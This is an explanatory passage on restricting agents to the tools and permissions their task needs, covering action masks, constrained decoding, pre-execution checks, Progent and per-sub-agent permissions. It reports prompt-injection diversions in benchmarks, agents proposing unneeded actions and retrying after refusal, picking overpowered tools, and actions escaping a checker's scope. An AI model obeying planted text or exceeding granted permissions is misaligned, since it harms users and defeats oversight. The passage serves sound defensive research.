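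The agent still has to learn how to respond to emergencies. It gets very little practice with an action that is available in only 1 of 200 episodes, so emergencies should be much more common in training than in actual use. Alternatively, a separate controller can take over in an emergency. The policy's mask then stays the same, but any guarantee about the whole system has to cover the controller too.

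### Adding a missing prohibition

None of these methods is designed to find a harmful action that the mask allows. SCALAR checks only whether the skill has achieved its stated effects, so a run that achieves them through harmful actions counts as a success. A language model analyzing that run might even infer that the harmful actions were necessary.

SCALAR's requirements and effects must use a fixed vocabulary of facts, which limits what anyone can find in the records. If the tea robot's vocabulary contains "the kettle is full" but nothing about fish, its records won't show that the tank is empty, and the language model couldn't write a rule about it even if they did. SCALAR suggests adding new facts when the language model requests them, or using a model that can interpret images, but tests neither idea.

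Trial runs have the same statistical limits here as in the search for missing requirements. If checks find no harm in 600 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% of runs at the 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to the kinds of harm that were checked for.

A harmful action is easy to exclude once someone has identified it. Stappert and colleagues point out that a business can apply a new mask to a trained policy without retraining it. The exclusion takes effect immediately and extends the guarantee. Restoring an action that was masked throughout training is harder, because the policy first has to learn when to use it.

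Excluding an action after training can still make other unwanted actions more likely. Suppose the trained robot takes water from the fish tank 98% of the time, uses the tap 1% of the time and drops the kettle 1% of the time. If a new mask excludes the tank, the other two probabilities rise to 50% each. The robot then needs further training with the new mask before anyone relies on it.

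## Limiting a language-model agent to the tools its task needs

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, programs that can, for example, search a mailbox, send a message or delete a file. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a recipient and some text, and a program called the harness carries out the call. An agent summarising the week's email doesn't need to send or delete anything, so a restriction derived from the task could exclude both tools. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

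A list of allowed tools is a coarse mask because a tool's effect depends on its arguments. An agent uses the same tool to write to a colleague or a stranger, just as a Craftax agent uses the same "do" action to chop a tree or hit a cow. Some systems therefore also restrict the arguments.

### Before or after the model writes the call

A language model draws each token from a softmax over its vocabulary, so a mask can block tokens the way it blocks moves in a game. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this technique, called constrained decoding. At each step, a program checks which tokens could continue the text in a permitted way and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the list of permitted tools omits the one for sending mail, the model can't finish writing that tool's name.

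Masking tool names can help or hurt an agent. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a mask on tool names raised one small model's rate of correct choices from 49.5% to 78.1% by eliminating formatting errors. On a different test, another model's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the mask led it to name a tool when none was suitable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a list of tool names is most likely to leave out the option of naming no tool. Losing the "do nothing" action hardly matters in Craftax, but an agent that must call a tool may send an unwanted message.

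The alternative is to let the model write any call and check it before the harness executes it. If the check refuses the call, the model gets an error message and can try something else. The two methods differ in how they meet the conditions for guaranteeing that an excluded action never occurs:

| Condition | Mask on next-token scores | Check before execution |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction applies every time, without exception | holds for all text from that decoder | holds if every call goes through the check |
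| The permissions belong to the current task | depends on whatever selects them | depends on whatever selects them |
| A command still has its expected effect | sees only the text of the call | can look up what the call refers to |
| Nothing else can send commands | fails if another agent or program can use the tools | holds if there is no other route to the tools |

For example, a file inside a project folder may be a link to a file outside it. A token mask can use only the file's name, but a check can follow the link before allowing or refusing access.

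Agent frameworks often restrict agents less than either method does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks and found that they control which tools are available but don't authorise individual calls by default, so an agent with a mail tool can write to anyone.

### Choosing the next tool from its effects

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes the closest equivalent of a mask derived from preconditions and effects. Each tool has a list of the facts it requires and the facts it produces. To move a dentist's appointment, for instance, the agent needs the event's identifier, which the search tool produces. A program finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the model only the first tool. After each call, the program updates the known facts and recomputes the sequence.

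Babu and Iyer compared this with other filters on 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks, using four language models and 100 tools:

| Tools the model could see | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All whose requirements were met | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All on the shortest path | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 |
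| Next on the shortest path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The third filter resembles a mask for invalid actions, and it did worse than no filter. Babu and Iyer point out that a tool the agent can use may not help with its task. That is equally true when all 100 tools are visible, so it doesn't explain why hiding about 94 of them lowered the success rate.

The 99% is partly due to the test's design. Each task had one intended sequence of tools, the filter had structured descriptions of them, and the model usually had only to fill in the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, while the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved from 48% to 94%. The experiment shows that a good specification is enough to choose tools, but it doesn't test bad specifications. Babu and Iyer warn that incomplete descriptions may hide tools the agent needs. Showing only one route also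 leaves the agent stuck if a tool fails, so they suggest adding fallback tools after a failure.

### When a language model writes the permissions

Few tools come with a full list of preconditions and effects. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows.

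In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages, which nobody could have worked out from the original request.

Changing the rules in response to an email is risky, because a stranger's email could also ask for new permissions. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, the program adopts new rules $P'$ automatically only if

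$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver checks whether new rules would allow any call that the current rules don't, and rules that would do so need approval. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but not grow, whatever the language model proposes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that include text planted to divert the agent. Progent reduced the share of successful diversions from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. However, the program approved every expansion of the rules automatically in this test, so its guarantee did not apply, and the result shows how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Rules based on the request alone, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the task description. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests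 that a person could review them without much effort. With human review of the rules, no diversion succeeded.

### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, apply task-derived permissions to agents that repair software. Before the agent reads any file, a language model uses the request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the repair will need. The harness then freezes this list of permissions. A coordinating agent divides the work among sub-agents, and each gets only part of the list. For example, the sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code.

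They compared four arrangements on five small repairs, with planted text requesting an action that the repair didn't need. Each arrangement had 75 runs.

| Permissions | Repairs completed | Runs in which the unneeded action occurred | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 | 47 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of prohibitions | 70 | 46 | 140 s |
| One list for the task | 68 | 33 | 194 s |
| A list for each sub-agent | 68 | 3 | 316 s |

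A single list for the task left many unneeded actions available because the repair required editing files and running commands. Separate lists work like separate masks for each skill. The model still proposed the unneeded action in 34 of the 75 runs and often repeated the request after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) instead withdraws each permission when the step that needed it ends.

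The fixed prohibitions made almost no difference because they covered familiar dangers, such as deleting whole folders, while the planted requests looked like ordinary work. Prohibitions did much better in *AgentSpec* by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), where people wrote rules for each field of use instead of deriving permissions from each task. One rule stops a household robot from pouring water onto anything that shouldn't get wet. With these rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. Rules that a language model wrote from examples caught about 71% of the robot's hazards.

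### Tasks that fail for lack of a permission

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a system refuses legitimate calls as well as how many attacks it stops. In the tests by Bouras and colleagues, seven of the 75 repairs with separate lists failed. In two, the language model had left out the permission to edit the source code. In two more, a sub-agent without that permission found the right correction, but the coordinator didn't pass the correction to a sub-agent that could make the edit. The other three ran out of time after the tests had passed.

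Missing permissions were more common in a larger test by Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. It used office requests labelled with the permissions they need, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. Two models predicted the permissions for 100 new requests:

| Model | Requests missing a needed permission | Requests given an unneeded permission |
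|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 examples | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 11% | 42% |

No agent carried out the requests, so these are predicted failures. Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of requests without a permission they need and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs) of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings tested. Weighted by risk, the full system removed 84.4% of the permissions that agents would otherwise hold, compared with 27.9% for permissions based only on a department's role. Both figures include permissions removed by mistake.

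In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models often omitted necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones in the same task. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Models did better when they first simulated the task to list every permission the task might need, then reviewed each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little.

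The evidence on withholding whole tools is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that filtering tools before the run reduced task success, because the filter couldn't allow some uses of a tool and block others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports success rates of 69.7% with such a filter and 67.1% without. But the 95% confidence interval for the rate with the filter runs from 59.2% to 80.3%, so the test could have missed a substantial loss.

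Replaying a known solution under the restrictions can reveal missing permissions. *Permission Denied* (2026) does this to check whether its test tasks are still possible. If the solution fails, the researchers try to write another that obeys the rules. This is close to the check that Potteiger and colleagues' masks lack, but it requires a known solution or someone to write one.

A system can also ask the user for permission. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), every blocked call opens a dialog. This lets a task continue when it lacks a permission it needs, but the user may approve too readily. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

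### Tools that can do almost anything

A shell is a tool that runs typed commands, including ones that delete files, install programs or contact other computers. An agent with a shell can therefore delete files even if it has no separate tool for deleting them.

Bouras and colleagues split compound commands and check every part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover a second command attached to the test command. But running the tests also runs the project's own code, so an agent that can edit that code and run the tests can run almost any program. Giving the two permissions to different sub-agents doesn't fully solve this, because one may run code the other has written.

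Some of an agent's actions bypass the permission check. When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, it misses any tools built into the agent. Tu and Tu cite outside tests of the automatic permission checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the checker's scope. For example, an agent may edit a file instead of running a command that would make the same change.

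A sandbox sets a firmer boundary by limiting which files and network connections a program can use, whatever command started it. Its guarantee covers access to those files and connections rather than the names of tools. However, a sandbox that lets an agent edit a file allows unwanted edits to it as well as requested ones. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend combining a sandbox with permission checks.

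Training can also make an agent less likely to use permissions it doesn't need. Tu and Tu trained a small model with penalties for exceeding the permissions a task required. The share of test runs that it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share in which it exceeded its permissions fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run scored about 98% and the other two about 86%. Even at 0.79%, an agent has about a 55% chance of exceeding its permissions at least once in 100 independent tasks, so Tu and Tu recommend using such training only in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.
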